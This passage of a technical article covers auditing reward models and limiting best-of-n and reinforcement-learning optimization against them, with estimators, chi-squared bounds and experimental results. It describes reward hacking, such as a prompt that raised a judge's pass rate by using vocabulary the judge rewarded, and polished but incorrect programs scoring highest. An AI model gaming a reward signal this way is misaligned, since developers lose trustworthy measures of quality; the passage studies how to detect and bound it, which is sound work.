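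| 100 responses, four ratings each | 0.57 | 0.076 |

Rating more responses gives a more precise estimate than rating the same responses more times. Extra ratings of a response reduce only the raters' noise, while a new response also reduces the error from sampling only some responses. Even with unlimited raters, an audit of 100 responses would have a standard error of 0.060, which is larger than that of an audit of 400 responses rated once each.

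This ordering reverses for a very good reward model. At a reliability of 0.50, two ratings per response are better when the corrected validity exceeds about 0.84. The true scores are then so close to the reward model's scores that rater noise causes most of the error.

Research on related problems mostly favors rating more items over rating each item more times. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove that the best way to find the more accurate of two binary classifiers is to collect one label for each of many items, rather than several labels per item and a majority vote. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating a set of documents once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) predicted how a panel of annotators would label an item. At all 15 budget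 settings, spreading a fixed number of labels over all the items worked better than concentrating them on a few, and the advantage was statistically significant at 14.

Some studies reach the opposite conclusion with other metrics. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) looked for the smallest total number of ratings that would give a reproducible comparison while accounting for human disagreement. On each dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough for at least one metric, and the design with the fewest ratings almost always had more than ten raters per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated comparisons between two models. More ratings per item helped most when the metric was the average distance from the human ratings, and more items helped most when the metric was the number of items on which one model beat the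 other. With 1,000 items, the distance metric needed at least 25 raters per item.

The disagreement probably arises because the metrics measure different things. Matching the spread of opinion about each item requires enough ratings per item to estimate that spread. An auditor can estimate a correlation over the whole sample without rating any single item accurately, because Spearman's formula corrects for the average amount of noise.

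The formula requires a reliability, though, which can't be estimated from 400 single ratings, so some responses must have two raters. If the audit has to supply its own reliability estimate, there is little reason to spread the ratings over more responses. The developer could rate 300 responses and have a second person rate 100 of them, for a standard error of 0.065. Having two people rate 200 responses gives 0.061 for the same money. (Both figures allow for the overlap between the ratings used for validity and for reliability.) A sensible plan is to collect two ratings for every response in the first audit, then mostly single ratings in later ones, as long as the raters, instructions and kind of response stay the same.

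### Stretching a few labels when the target is an average

Some statistical methods combine a few human labels with many scores from a reward model or a language model judge to estimate the average quality of a system's responses, such as the share that people would accept. These methods do not estimate how well the scores track human judgment.

One method is the 1978 Rogan–Gladen estimator, $(w-\alpha)/(s-\alpha)$, which is the formula for accept-or-reject labels from the section on rater noise. Here $w$ is the share of responses that the judge accepts, $s$ is the judge's sensitivity and $\alpha$ is its false-positive rate. The auditor measures $w$ on the many unlabelled responses, and $s$ and $\alpha$ on the few that people have labelled. The method assumes that $s$ and $\alpha$ are the same in both sets, but the share of acceptable responses may differ.

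The other method, prediction-powered inference, averages the judge's verdicts on the unlabelled responses and then adds the average gap between human labels and verdicts on the labelled ones. With $J$ for the judge's verdicts, $H$ for human labels and bars for averages,

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}}=\bar J_{\text{unlabelled}}+\left(\bar H_{\text{labelled}}-\bar J_{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

It assumes that the judge's average error is the same in both sets, which random sampling ensures. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight $\lambda$:

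$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI++}}=\bar H_{\text{labelled}}+\lambda\left(\bar J_{\text{unlabelled}}-\bar J_{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

A weight of 1 gives the original method and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The auditor chooses the weight that minimizes the variance.

PPI++ also works with reward-model scores and graded ratings. The scores' arbitrary zero point cancels out, and $\lambda$ converts points of score into points of rating. In the running example, ratings rise by 0.90 points for each standard deviation of score. If 10,000 unlabelled responses score 0.1 standard deviations higher on average than the 200 in the audit, PPI++ raises the estimated average rating by about 0.09 points.

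If a new version of the system raises the share of acceptable responses from 60% to 90%, the two methods give different estimates from the old labels. The earlier judge accepts 90% of acceptable responses and 30% of the others, so its acceptance rate rises from 66% to 84%. Rogan–Gladen still gives the correct 90%, but prediction-powered inference subtracts the 6-point overestimate measured on the old labels and gives 78%.

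But optimization can also change the judge's error rates, especially if the developer optimizes against the judge itself. Suppose the new version's responses are still acceptable only 60% of the time, but the judge now accepts 60% of the bad ones instead of 30%. The judge then accepts 78% of all responses. Rogan–Gladen gives 80% and prediction-powered inference gives 72%, so both show an improvement that did not happen. Only new labels on the new system's responses would reveal the mistake.

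Fiedler found an error of this kind on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions. For one judge on biology questions, the gap between $s$ and $\alpha$ was 0.09 on answers from one language model and 0.38 on answers from another. Using the same error rates for both models can distort the comparison between them, and one such comparison on the biology questions favored the wrong model with high confidence. Fiedler advises auditors to check the gap separately for each system before trusting any corrected estimate.

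### How many labels a judge can save

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends the Rogan–Gladen estimator because it tolerates a change in the share of acceptable responses. The paper also gives an interval that accounts for the error in $s$ and $\alpha$. In simulations with 1,000 unlabelled and 200 labelled responses, this interval contained the true value about 95% of the time.

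An auditor can shorten the confidence interval by choosing how many acceptable and unacceptable responses to label. A pilot of about ten of each kind gives rough error rates, which a formula uses to set the mix for the rest. If the judge accepts half of all responses and errs three times as often on unacceptable ones as on acceptable ones, the formula gives about 1.7 unacceptable responses for each acceptable one. The auditor needs some advance knowledge of which responses are acceptable, for instance from an earlier dataset. Using the judge's own verdicts to select them would distort the error rates.

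Lee and colleagues also compared their method with ignoring the judge and averaging the same number of human labels. If the judge is equally accurate on good and bad responses, it must be right more than about 85% of the time for their method to give a more precise estimate, even in the most favorable case. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough on votes from Chatbot Arena, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chatbot answers.

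Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare the two families of methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They prove that when the labelled responses are a random sample, prediction-powered inference has lower variance in large samples than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. For accept-or-reject labels, PPI++ with the best weight has the lowest variance possible. In simulations with a judge that was right 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

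They then estimated how often people preferred one language model to another on Chatbot Arena, using 41 to 49 human votes per comparison and a judge's verdicts on the rest. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with the original method and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. The usual formula applied to the human votes alone would give about 23 to 26 points, so these judges seem to have added nothing useful.

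Lee et al. and Chen et al. disagree mainly about which situation matters. An auditor who can label a random sample from the system under evaluation should use PPI++. Rogan–Gladen makes sense when the labels come from elsewhere and the auditor has good reason to think the judge's error rates carry over.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, show how little any such method can gain. If $r$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, even unlimited verdicts can multiply the effective number of labels by at most

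$$\frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

For accept-or-reject labels, they prove that no unbiased method that uses only the labels and verdicts can do better. The same expression gives the gain from PPI++ with graded ratings. At the observed validity of 0.45, the factor is 1.25, so 200 single ratings combined with the reward model give about the same precision as 250 ratings alone. The observed validity is the right one to use because the labels still contain the raters' noise. That noise caps observed validity at 0.71, so even a perfect reward model could at most double the value of single ratings.

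Dorner and colleagues also prove that a judge saves at most half the human labels if it agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated model answers correctly. In their experiments on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the saving was often much smaller, and it exceeded half only when leading models judged a far weaker one. Even a judge that often agrees with people may save no labels. For example, when people accept most responses, a judge that accepts most of them at random will usually agree with people.

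The limit applies when judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. When judging is much easier, a judge can make fewer mistakes than the model it evaluates and save more labels. A judge that makes half as many mistakes could save up to three quarters of the labels.

None of these methods improves the validity estimate itself much. Prediction-powered inference gives the right average even when the judge's verdicts are unrelated to quality, so a precise average isn't evidence that the reward model is valid. The developer can learn exactly how scores are distributed from unlabelled scores. If scores and ratings are jointly normal, knowing this would narrow the interval of 0.52 to 0.76 by only about 5%, and narrowing it further takes more human ratings.

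## From a validity estimate to a limit on optimization

The audit in the running example gives a corrected validity of 0.64, with a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.77. The limit on n that follows from this figure depends mostly on what the developer assumes about high-scoring responses. If the developer assumes that quality keeps rising linearly with the score, n has no limit. If the developer relies only on the correlation, the limit is below 10.

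### The expected gain if the straight line continues

If scores are normal, the highest of n scores lies on average $e_n$ standard deviations above the mean, where $e_n$ is the expected maximum of n standard normal numbers. It is 1.03 for n = 4 and 1.77 for n = 16. If the average true score also rises in a straight line with the reward model's score, the expected gain from best-of-n is

$$\text{gain}=r_{ST}\;\sigma_T\;e_n$$

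Personnel psychologists use the same formula to estimate the value of a selection test. Hubert Brogden derived it in the 1940s, with the average standardized test score of the people hired in place of $e_n$. In this formula, validity is the share of the gain from perfect selection that the test achieves. At a validity of 0.64, selecting with the reward model improves true scores by 64% as much as selecting with a perfect one, for any n.

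Rater noise cancels out of this formula, as it did for the slope of ratings on scores. The gain is 0.46 rating standard deviations at n = 4 and 0.79 at n = 16, whether the developer uses the observed validity or the corrected one, as long as each is paired with its own standard deviation.

The predicted gain grows ever more slowly but never falls, so the formula cannot set a limit on optimization. It can also be badly wrong. In the made-up case from the first section, half of all responses were correct, the scores of incorrect responses were more spread out than those of correct responses, and scores had a correlation of 0.30 with correctness.

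| n | Share correct, straight-line prediction | Share correct, actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 59% | 59% |
| 3 | 63% | 59% |
| 8 | 71% | 50% |
| 64 | 85% | 16% |

The prediction is accurate at n = 2, but by n = 8 the whole gain has gone.

### Correlated proxies and the worst case

Laidlaw and colleagues do not assume linearity. They call a score an r-correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward is r, for some r above zero, on the starting policy's behavior. The score and the true reward may disagree by any amount on behavior the starting policy never shows. They define reward hacking as a case where a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the starting policy. For a language model that answers single prompts, "behavior" means responses, so r is the kind of correlation that an audit estimates.

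Their remedy is to maximize the average score minus a penalty:

$$\text{average score}-\sigma_S\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

Here $\sigma_S$ is the standard deviation of scores under the starting policy, and $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence from that policy. A weaker correlation means a larger penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if optimization raises the average score by more than the penalty, the true reward has risen too. They also construct cases in which a better policy exists but no policy passes this test, so failing it is not evidence of harm.

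Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpened the result by solving for the worst true reward that is consistent with the correlation. Let $g$ be the rise in the average score, in standard deviations of the starting policy's scores. Their bound is

$$\text{gain in true reward}\;\ge\; r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$$

in standard deviations of the true reward. To see where it comes from, split the standardized true reward into two parts, $r$ times the standardized score and $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the score. Optimization raises the first part by $rg$. The remainder could move either way, but not without limit. When a policy changes by a divergence of $\chi^2$, the average of any quantity with a standard deviation of 1 can shift by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The rise in the score has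 already accounted for $g$ of that shift, which leaves at most $\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$ for the remainder. The worst case is that all of it goes in the wrong direction.

The bound is above zero, and improvement is guaranteed, when

$$\chi^2<\frac{g^2}{1-r^2}$$

The same condition follows from Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty. The newer bound guarantees a larger gain whenever the condition holds, but it does not extend the range over which some gain is guaranteed.

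### The validity that each n requires

For best-of-n, the chi-squared divergence is $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$, and $g$ equals $e_n$ when scores are normal. Solving the condition for $r$ gives the smallest validity that guarantees an improvement over the starting policy.

| n | Rise in average score, g | Chi-squared | Validity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
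| 4 | 1.03 | 1.29 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.78 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 3.27 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 7.26 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 31.3 | 0.91 |

The required validity rises quickly with n because the divergence grows roughly as n/2 while the score increases more and more slowly. At n = 1,000, the reward model would need a validity of 0.99.

In the running example, the corrected validity of 0.64 allows n = 8. The lower confidence limit of 0.50 allows n = 5, and the upper limit of 0.77 would allow about n = 17. Collecting sixteen times as many ratings only doubles the n allowed by the lower confidence limit. With 50 responses, that limit is 0.37, which allows n = 3, and with 800 responses it is 0.57, which allows n = 6.

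If scores aren't normal, the developer can measure $g$ directly by scoring a few thousand unrated responses and simulating best-of-n on them. In the made-up case with correct and incorrect responses, the required validity at n = 2 is 0.30 instead of 0.21. The actual correlation is just above 0.30, so the condition allows n = 2 and no more. The share of correct responses peaks at n = 3, where it is only slightly higher than at n = 2, and doesn't fall below the starting 50% until n = 9.

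These limits only ensure that the result is no worse than the starting policy. The guaranteed gain is largest at a smaller n, as the table shows for a validity of 0.64. Both columns are in standard deviations of true scores.

| n | Expected gain with a straight line | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 1.12 | −0.45 |
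| 64 | 1.49 | −2.42 |

A negative guarantee means only that the correlation alone is not enough to rule out a fall in quality of that size. A developer who wanted the best guarantee would choose n = 3, whereas one who trusted the straight line would sample as many responses as the computing budget allowed.

### Which validity to use

In their main experiments, neither group estimated r from an audit. Laidlaw and colleagues knew the true reward in every test environment, so they could try a range of penalties and report the one that worked best. Liu and colleagues trained policies with several assumed values of r and kept the value whose policy had the best worst-case result. That value was 0.3 for a traffic simulator, 0.9 for a simulator of insulin treatment and 0.4 for a language model. These values are settings for the algorithm and don't measure how well the proxy tracks the true reward.

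In an appendix, Liu and colleagues suggest that a developer without access to the true reward could label a sample of the starting policy's behavior, compute the correlation, and use the lower end of its confidence interval. The lower end is safe because, as long as the average score has risen, a higher real correlation only improves the bound. However, their suggestion treats the labels as the true reward, and human ratings contain noise.

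That noise cancelled out in the straight-line formula, but it does not cancel out here. Using the observed validity of 0.45 gives a limit of n = 4, which is valid but stricter than necessary, because it allows for the possibility that all the variation in ratings unrelated to the score lowers the ratings at high scores. Half of the variance in a single rating is random error, which averages zero at every score and so cannot have this effect. The corrected validity removes that error, which raises the limit to 8.

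The correction makes the limit depend on the reliability estimate. If the developer used a reliability of 0.706 from a filtered dataset, the corrected validity would be 0.54 and the limit 5. If the developer used an unsuitable index and got a reliability of 0.35, the corrected validity would be 0.76 and the limit 16. Underestimating reliability is the dangerous mistake because it makes the reward model look better than it is and sets the limit too high.

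The correlation also has to apply to the starting policy's responses, because the divergence measures distance from that policy. For the same reward model, an audit of only the top half of responses by score, with an uncorrected correlation of 0.34, would give a limit of n = 3, while an unrestricted audit corrected for noise would give a limit of n = 8.

Laidlaw and colleagues' definition pools all prompts, but for best-of-n both the correlation and $g$ should again be measured within prompts. For Landesberg's GPT-5 judge, switching from the pooled correlation to the within-prompt one lowers the limit from n = 4 to n = 2.

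The guarantee covers only the quantity that the validity refers to. A validity of 0.64 for true scores guarantees that average approval will not fall at n = 8. If outside checks put the correlation with intended quality between 0.43 and 0.76, the limit on n for intended quality lies between 4 and 16, and a cautious developer would use 4.

### Stopping when the direction of change turns

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) derives a rule for when to stop optimizing, based on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. For example, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, and the starting policy gives each equally often.

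| Response | Score | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

Average quality starts at 3. The steepest way to raise the average score is to take probability from C and give two thirds of it to A and one third to B. When C's probability reaches zero, average quality has risen to 4.44. After that, the score can rise only if probability moves from B to A, which lowers quality to 4. The reward model did not change at that point, but C had no probability left to give, so optimization had to take a new direction, which happened to lower quality as it raised the score.

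Two sets of values that correlate at r can be treated as directions separated by the angle whose cosine is r. In this example, score and quality correlate at 0.93, so the angle between them is 22 degrees. Any change within 90 degrees of the quality direction improves quality. The developer doesn't know the quality direction, only that it lies within 22 degrees of the score direction. A change within 68 degrees of the score direction therefore still improves quality, since 68 and 22 make 90. The rule is to stop training once the angle between the change and the score direction exceeds 68 degrees. In the example, that angle is 0 degrees on the first stretch and 79 degrees after the turn, so training stops at the turn, when C has disappeared and quality is at its highest on the path.

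The chi-squared condition comes from applying the same geometry to the whole change from the starting policy instead of to each step. Checking each step is stricter because it rules out any fall along the way. For best-of-n with normal scores, the stepwise check requires a validity of 0.21 to go from n = 1 to n = 2, 0.63 to go from 2 to 3, and 0.78 to go from 3 to 4. The corrected validity of 0.64 is just high enough for n = 3, while the lower limit of 0.50 is high enough only for n = 2.

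This version weights each response by how often the starting policy gives it, as an audit does. The angle in Karwowski and colleagues' rule weights all possible behavior equally. For a language model, that would include every possible string of text, nearly all of it gibberish, so an audit of ordinary responses cannot estimate the angle. Their rule suits small environments where someone can list all the states and actions.

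### Measured curves

The straight-line formula and the worst-case bound give very different limits, and experiments show where some real reward models fall between them. The reward models that Gao and colleagues optimized against had 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and the one that stood in for human judges had 6 billion. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple curves fitted the gain in the large model's "gold" score:

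$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ describes how soon it turns down. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, then tested its prediction on values up to 60,000. This test makes the curve more convincing than one fitted after the fact. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so a developer could in principle use smaller reward models to predict where quality would peak for a larger one.

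Gao and colleagues also found that a language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A limit might therefore carry over between starting policies of different sizes. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning had the same effect on gold scores as stopping early, though they warn that this could depend on their training settings. They also found weak evidence that reward models with equal accuracy on held-out labels were equally robust to optimization at n = 1,000, whether the accuracy came from more data or a larger model. If that is right, measuring agreement on ordinary responses gives some information about how a reward model behaves under strong selection.

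The large reward model labeled the training data for the small ones, without any rater noise, and then provided the gold scores used to judge the results. The curves therefore show only how far optimization against a small model can go before the large model's score falls. If the large model shared a bias toward long answers with the people who trained it, optimization could make answers longer without lowering the gold score. Intended quality could then peak before the gold score does.

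Aouad and colleagues ask how the limit should change with the amount of preference data behind the reward model. They treat the qualities of possible responses as independent normal values with standard deviation $\sigma$, and prove that no method can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the limit on KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data, and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term is a ceiling that applies even to a perfect reward model. At n = 16, for example, the KL divergence is 1.84 and the ceiling is $1.92\sigma$, slightly above the $1.77\sigma$ that perfect selection would gain. The second term reflects what the data can teach. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the data contain no information about the rest.

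Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL limit should grow as $\ln(pM)$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a prompt. A lower limit wastes information, and a higher one risks overoptimization. The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ is close to $\ln n-1$, so $n$ can grow in proportion to $M$. But nobody has measured $p$. With 300,000 comparisons, the rule suggests an $n$ of about 8,000 if $p$ is 1 in 100 and about 800 if it is 1 in 1,000. The rule is therefore more useful for adjusting a working limit as the training data grow than for setting the first one.

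To test the theory, they had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on different amounts of this data. For each, they found the n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. With the smallest reward models, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this highest score. A curve in $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, while curves in $\sqrt M$ and $M$ explained 80% and 57%. The pattern held when random noise changed about a third of the labels. These curves were fitted to the highest score rather than the n that produced it, so they support the recommended limit only indirectly. The theory also assumes that the reward model makes good use of its data, whereas the chi-squared bound allows for any error consistent with the correlation.

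KL divergence is a poor guide to risk when the reward model or the optimization method changes. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a policy can move far from its starting point in directions where the score stays accurate, or move slightly and reach a region where the score is wrong. In one production system, a revised prompt raised the pass rate on one of a judge's criteria from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge rewarded, but the system's precision in identifying defects, which was its job, did not change. A developer therefore needs to check a KL limit that worked for one reward model before applying it to another.

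The chi-squared guarantee has a different weakness in reinforcement learning, where the divergence becomes very large. Suppose training makes each word of a typical 500-word response 1% more likely. The whole response is then about 145 times as likely. If that held for all the tuned policy's responses, the KL divergence would be 5.0, which is unremarkable, but chi-squared would be 144. At a validity of 0.64, the average score would have to rise by more than 9 standard deviations to guarantee an improvement. A developer who uses reinforcement learning will rarely have such a guarantee and has to rely on measured curves or fresh ratings during training.

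### What a wrong limit costs

In an experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, a limit that was too loose did far more harm than one that was too tight. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter language model against a small reward model, using a much larger reward model as the true reward, and varied the strength of the chi-squared penalty.

| Strength of the penalty | True reward |
|---|---|
| One tenth of the best setting | 9.2 |
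| Best setting | 16.9 |
| Ten times the best setting | 16.7 |
| A thousand times the best setting | 16.1 |
| Starting policy, for comparison | 16.4 |

Optimization could add at most about half a point. A penalty ten times too weak lost more than seven points, while one ten times too strong lost only 0.2.

Gao and colleagues' curves imply a milder version of the same asymmetry. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, they found that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grows roughly in proportion to the steps. Under their formula, stopping after half the ideal number of steps keeps 85% of the maximum gain, training for twice the ideal number keeps 61%, and training for 2.7 times the ideal number keeps none.

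Overshooting by accident is harder with best-of-n, because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Suppose quality peaks at a KL divergence of 4, or an n of about 150. The formula then gives three quarters of the maximum gain at n = 6, and the gain doesn't disappear until n reaches about 24 million. If a reward model behaves like this, a developer who picks n = 6 out of caution gives up a quarter of the possible improvement, and one who picks n = 1,000 loses little. In the made-up case with correct and incorrect responses, a large n does much more harm, since only 16% of the selected responses are correct by n = 64. A correlation of 0.30 is compatible with either pattern.

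Caution also reduced true reward in the experiments. On a language model, Liu and colleagues' worst-case method reached a true reward of 16.32, compared with 16.51 for Laidlaw and colleagues' method and 15.97 for the starting policy. Assuming too low a correlation sometimes did more harm. In theory, it should only keep the policy near its starting point, but in all four of the other environments, policies trained with r set to 0.1 earned less true reward than the starting policy. In one, where a simulated robot waters tomatoes, the starting policy earned 5.96. The trained policy earned 8.24 with r set to 0.4, but only 0.16 with r set to 0.7 and 0.13 with r set to 0.1. Training probably failed at 0.1 because the algorithm had to estimate the divergence with a separate neural network, and a strong penalty on a poor estimate can push training in odd directions. Best-of-n avoids this problem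 because its divergence follows from n.

The developer in the running example can defend n = 5 on the audit alone. If true score rises linearly with reward model score, n = 5 gains 0.52 rating standard deviations, about half of the 1.05 available at n = 64. Whether to use a larger n depends on how plausible the worst case is. For n = 16 and a validity of 0.64, the worst case is that quality rises with score up to about the 80th percentile of scores, then falls steeply. Responses in the top 5% by score would then average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean true score, whereas a linear relationship would put them 1.3 above it.

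The audit already contains about ten responses from that top 5%. Ratings that low would be hard to miss, even with two noisy raters, so the developer can probably rule out this particular worst case by checking those ten responses. The chi-squared bound uses only the correlation, so it doesn't reflect this evidence. For n = 100, though, the fall in quality could be confined to roughly the top 2% of scores, where the audit has about four responses.

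## Auditing the highest-scoring responses directly

As n grows, best-of-n picks responses from a smaller and smaller fraction at the top of the score range, and a random audit includes very few responses from that fraction.

| Part of the score range | Responses in a random audit of 200 | Selections at n = 4 | At n = 16 | At n = 64 | At n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | 100 | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
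| 50th to 90th percentile | 80 | 59% | 19% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 90th to 99th percentile | 18 | 30% | 67% | 52% | 8% |
| Top 1% | 2 | 4% | 15% | 47% | 92% |

All 200 responses contribute to the correlation, but at n = 64, nearly half of the selected responses come from the top 1% and almost none from the bottom 90%.

The remedy is to rate high-scoring responses on purpose. A correlation computed only from those responses would need Thorndike's correction, but here the developer needs only the average quality at each score level. Choosing responses by score does not distort that average.

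### The rank-quality curve

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, base their analysis on a curve of average quality by score rank. Take a response that outscores a fraction $u$ of the starting policy's responses to the same prompt, and let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality of responses at that rank. Best-of-n makes such a response $nu^{n-1}$ times as likely as before, so the average quality of the selected response is

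$$V(n)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du$$

The formula was already in use. Gui and colleagues credit it to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025).

In the made-up case from the first section, where scores vary more among incorrect responses than among correct ones, 67% of responses at the median score are correct. That share peaks at 70% around the 69th percentile, then falls to 48% at the 95th and 11% at the 99th.

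The effect of one more sample shows why the shape of the curve matters. An extra response changes the selection only if it outscores the best of the first n. For any rank $u$, the chance that the first n all fall below it and the new one lands above it is $u^n(1-u)$. Adding up the rises and falls of the curve with these weights gives

$$V(n+1)-V(n)=\int_0^1 u^n(1-u)\,dQ(u)$$

The weights are largest at $u=n/(n+1)$, so the change in quality from 99 samples to 100 depends mostly on the slope of the curve near the 99th percentile. If the curve never falls, every term is zero or positive, and a larger n never lowers quality. If the curve has a single peak, so does best-of-n quality, and the developer can stop at the first n where one more sample no longer helps, which is n = 3 in the made-up case.

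Best-of-n quality can have more than one turning point, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it has at most one for any bounded measure of quality. Suppose the only good responses are those between the 50th and 80th percentiles of score, plus the top 0.1%. Best-of-n then picks a good response 30% of the time at n = 1, 39% at n = 2, 3% at n = 20 and 63% at n = 1,000. Gui and colleagues prove only that best-of-n quality cannot have more turning points than the curve, which is consistent with this example. The stopping rule is therefore safe only when the curve has one peak.

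Khalaf and colleagues also offer an algorithm, HedgeTune, that uses paired scores and true qualities to find the n at which quality stops rising. They tested it on 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, using a second reward model's scores as the true qualities. No developer could buy human ratings on that scale, so auditors who rely on human ratings have to choose which part of the curve to measure.

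### How errors behave at extreme scores

Suppose the score is quality plus an independent error, and quality has an upper limit. Gui and colleagues show that the top of the curve then depends on how quickly large errors become rare. For example, let half the responses be good (quality 1) and half bad (quality 0). The table shows the share of good responses at a given score for three kinds of error, each with a scale of 1.

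| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 73% | 55% |

A score of 10 means either a good response with an error of 9 or a bad one with an error of 10. If errors are normal, an error of 10 is about 13,000 times rarer than an error of 9, so the response is almost certainly good. Laplace errors have thicker tails, and each extra point of error is 2.7 times rarer at any size, so the probability that a response is good levels off as its score rises. Student's t errors have heavier tails still, and an error of 10 is only 1.5 times rarer than one of 9. At higher scores the two errors become about equally likely, and the score no longer helps distinguish good responses from bad ones.

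A larger n therefore never lowers quality when errors are normal or Laplace. With heavy-tailed errors, quality returns to the starting policy's average as n grows, so if any n beats random choice, some finite n is best. For the t errors in the table, the best n is 11.

A higher correlation delays this decline but does not prevent it. In simulations with a very heavy-tailed error, increasing the correlation between score and quality from 0.5 to 0.95 raised the best n from 12 to only 32.

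Even normal errors can make selection worse if they are larger for bad responses than for good ones. The highest scores then belong mostly to bad responses with large errors, and best-of-n eventually does worse than random choice. In one simulation of this kind, the correlation was 0.8 and the reward model ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly. Quality peaked at n = 32 and had fallen by 0.6 standard deviations at n = 512. An audit that reported only the correlation or the accuracy could not have detected this problem.

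Heavy-tailed errors can also make the usual KL penalty in reinforcement learning ineffective. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, with such errors, some policies reach arbitrarily high average scores with almost no KL divergence and no gain in quality. Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$, so that one response in a million has an error above 1,000. A policy that gives such responses 0.5% of the time and is otherwise unchanged raises the average score by at least 5 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.04. If the policy instead gives responses with errors above a million, it needs only one in 200,000 for the same gain, and the KL divergence is below 0.0001. The chi-squared divergence is about 25 in both cases, so a chi-squared penalty would discourage policies that a KL penalty barely affects.

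Kwa and colleagues prove that loosening the KL penalty raises quality indefinitely if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. The scores they examined looked light-tailed. One 7-billion-parameter reward model gave roughly normal scores to 16,000 responses from a chat model, and a search for strings with extreme scores found none high enough to exploit easily. But light-tailed scores only suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice.

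### Why a rising curve does not justify a larger n

A developer who has seen quality rise up to n = 100 may be tempted to try n = 10,000. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite set of responses can justify this. If two curves differ only in the top fraction $\delta$ of ranks, their best-of-n qualities differ by at most

$$(\text{range of quality})\times\left(1-(1-\delta)^n\right)$$

because best-of-n has to select something from that top fraction before the difference matters. Suppose the reward model fails only on the top one in 10,000 responses. The failure can change average quality at n = 100 by at most 1% of the range. At n = 10,000, the selected response comes from the failing part 63% of the time.

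For any tested n and any margin of error, some curve matches the data within that margin but returns to average quality at a larger n. A developer can rule this out only by assuming something about the error tail or by testing at that larger n.

### A test on 65 tasks and reward models

Gui and colleagues used public data released with Frick and colleagues' study to check how often real reward models fail on the responses they score highest. For each prompt, the data have 32 responses from one of four language models. The five tasks are mathematics, science questions, general exam questions, programming and following instructions. Pairing each task with each of 13 reward models gives 65 combinations. Their tail statistic is the share of correct responses among the four highest-scoring of the 32, minus the share among all 32. A negative value means that the top four are correct less often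 than the full set.

Six combinations, all in programming, had negative values. With one reward model, correctness peaked at n = 2 and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at n = 32. With another, it fell from the start, by 16.5 points in total. The highest-scoring incorrect programs looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs, and more of them included documentation.

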